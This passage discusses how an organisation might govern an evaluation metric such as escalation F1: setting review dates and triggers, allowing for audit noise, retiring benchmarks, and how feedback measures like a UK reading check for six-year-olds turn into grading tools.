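Manheim recommends setting a date for reviewing each metric and deciding in advance which events should trigger an earlier review. For escalation F1, the triggers might be that a trivial policy passes, that a canary reveals a leak, that nearly every candidate scores between 0.80 and 0.82, or that audits repeatedly give a lower F1 than the test does. The last trigger has to allow for noise, because with 1,000 audited cases the range for recall is about 0.20 wide, and a gap of 0.05 in one audit is weak evidence of a real difference.

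Agreeing early on the conditions for dropping a metric matters because the people who want to drop it may be the ones whose system has just failed it. OpenAI documented its reasons well when it stopped supporting two coding benchmarks, but neither decision seems to have followed from a rule set in advance, and the best models had already reached high scores.

Replacing a metric makes old and new results hard to compare. An organisation can reduce this problem by calculating both metrics for several releases and examining the releases where they disagree. It could also keep the old metric for diagnosis but not base decisions on it. Manheim thinks many measures are more useful as feedback than as a basis for rewards, but shows how easily feedback can become a basis for rewards with the example of a reading check for six-year-olds. Researchers in the UK developed and validated the check to find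 children who needed help, and it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.
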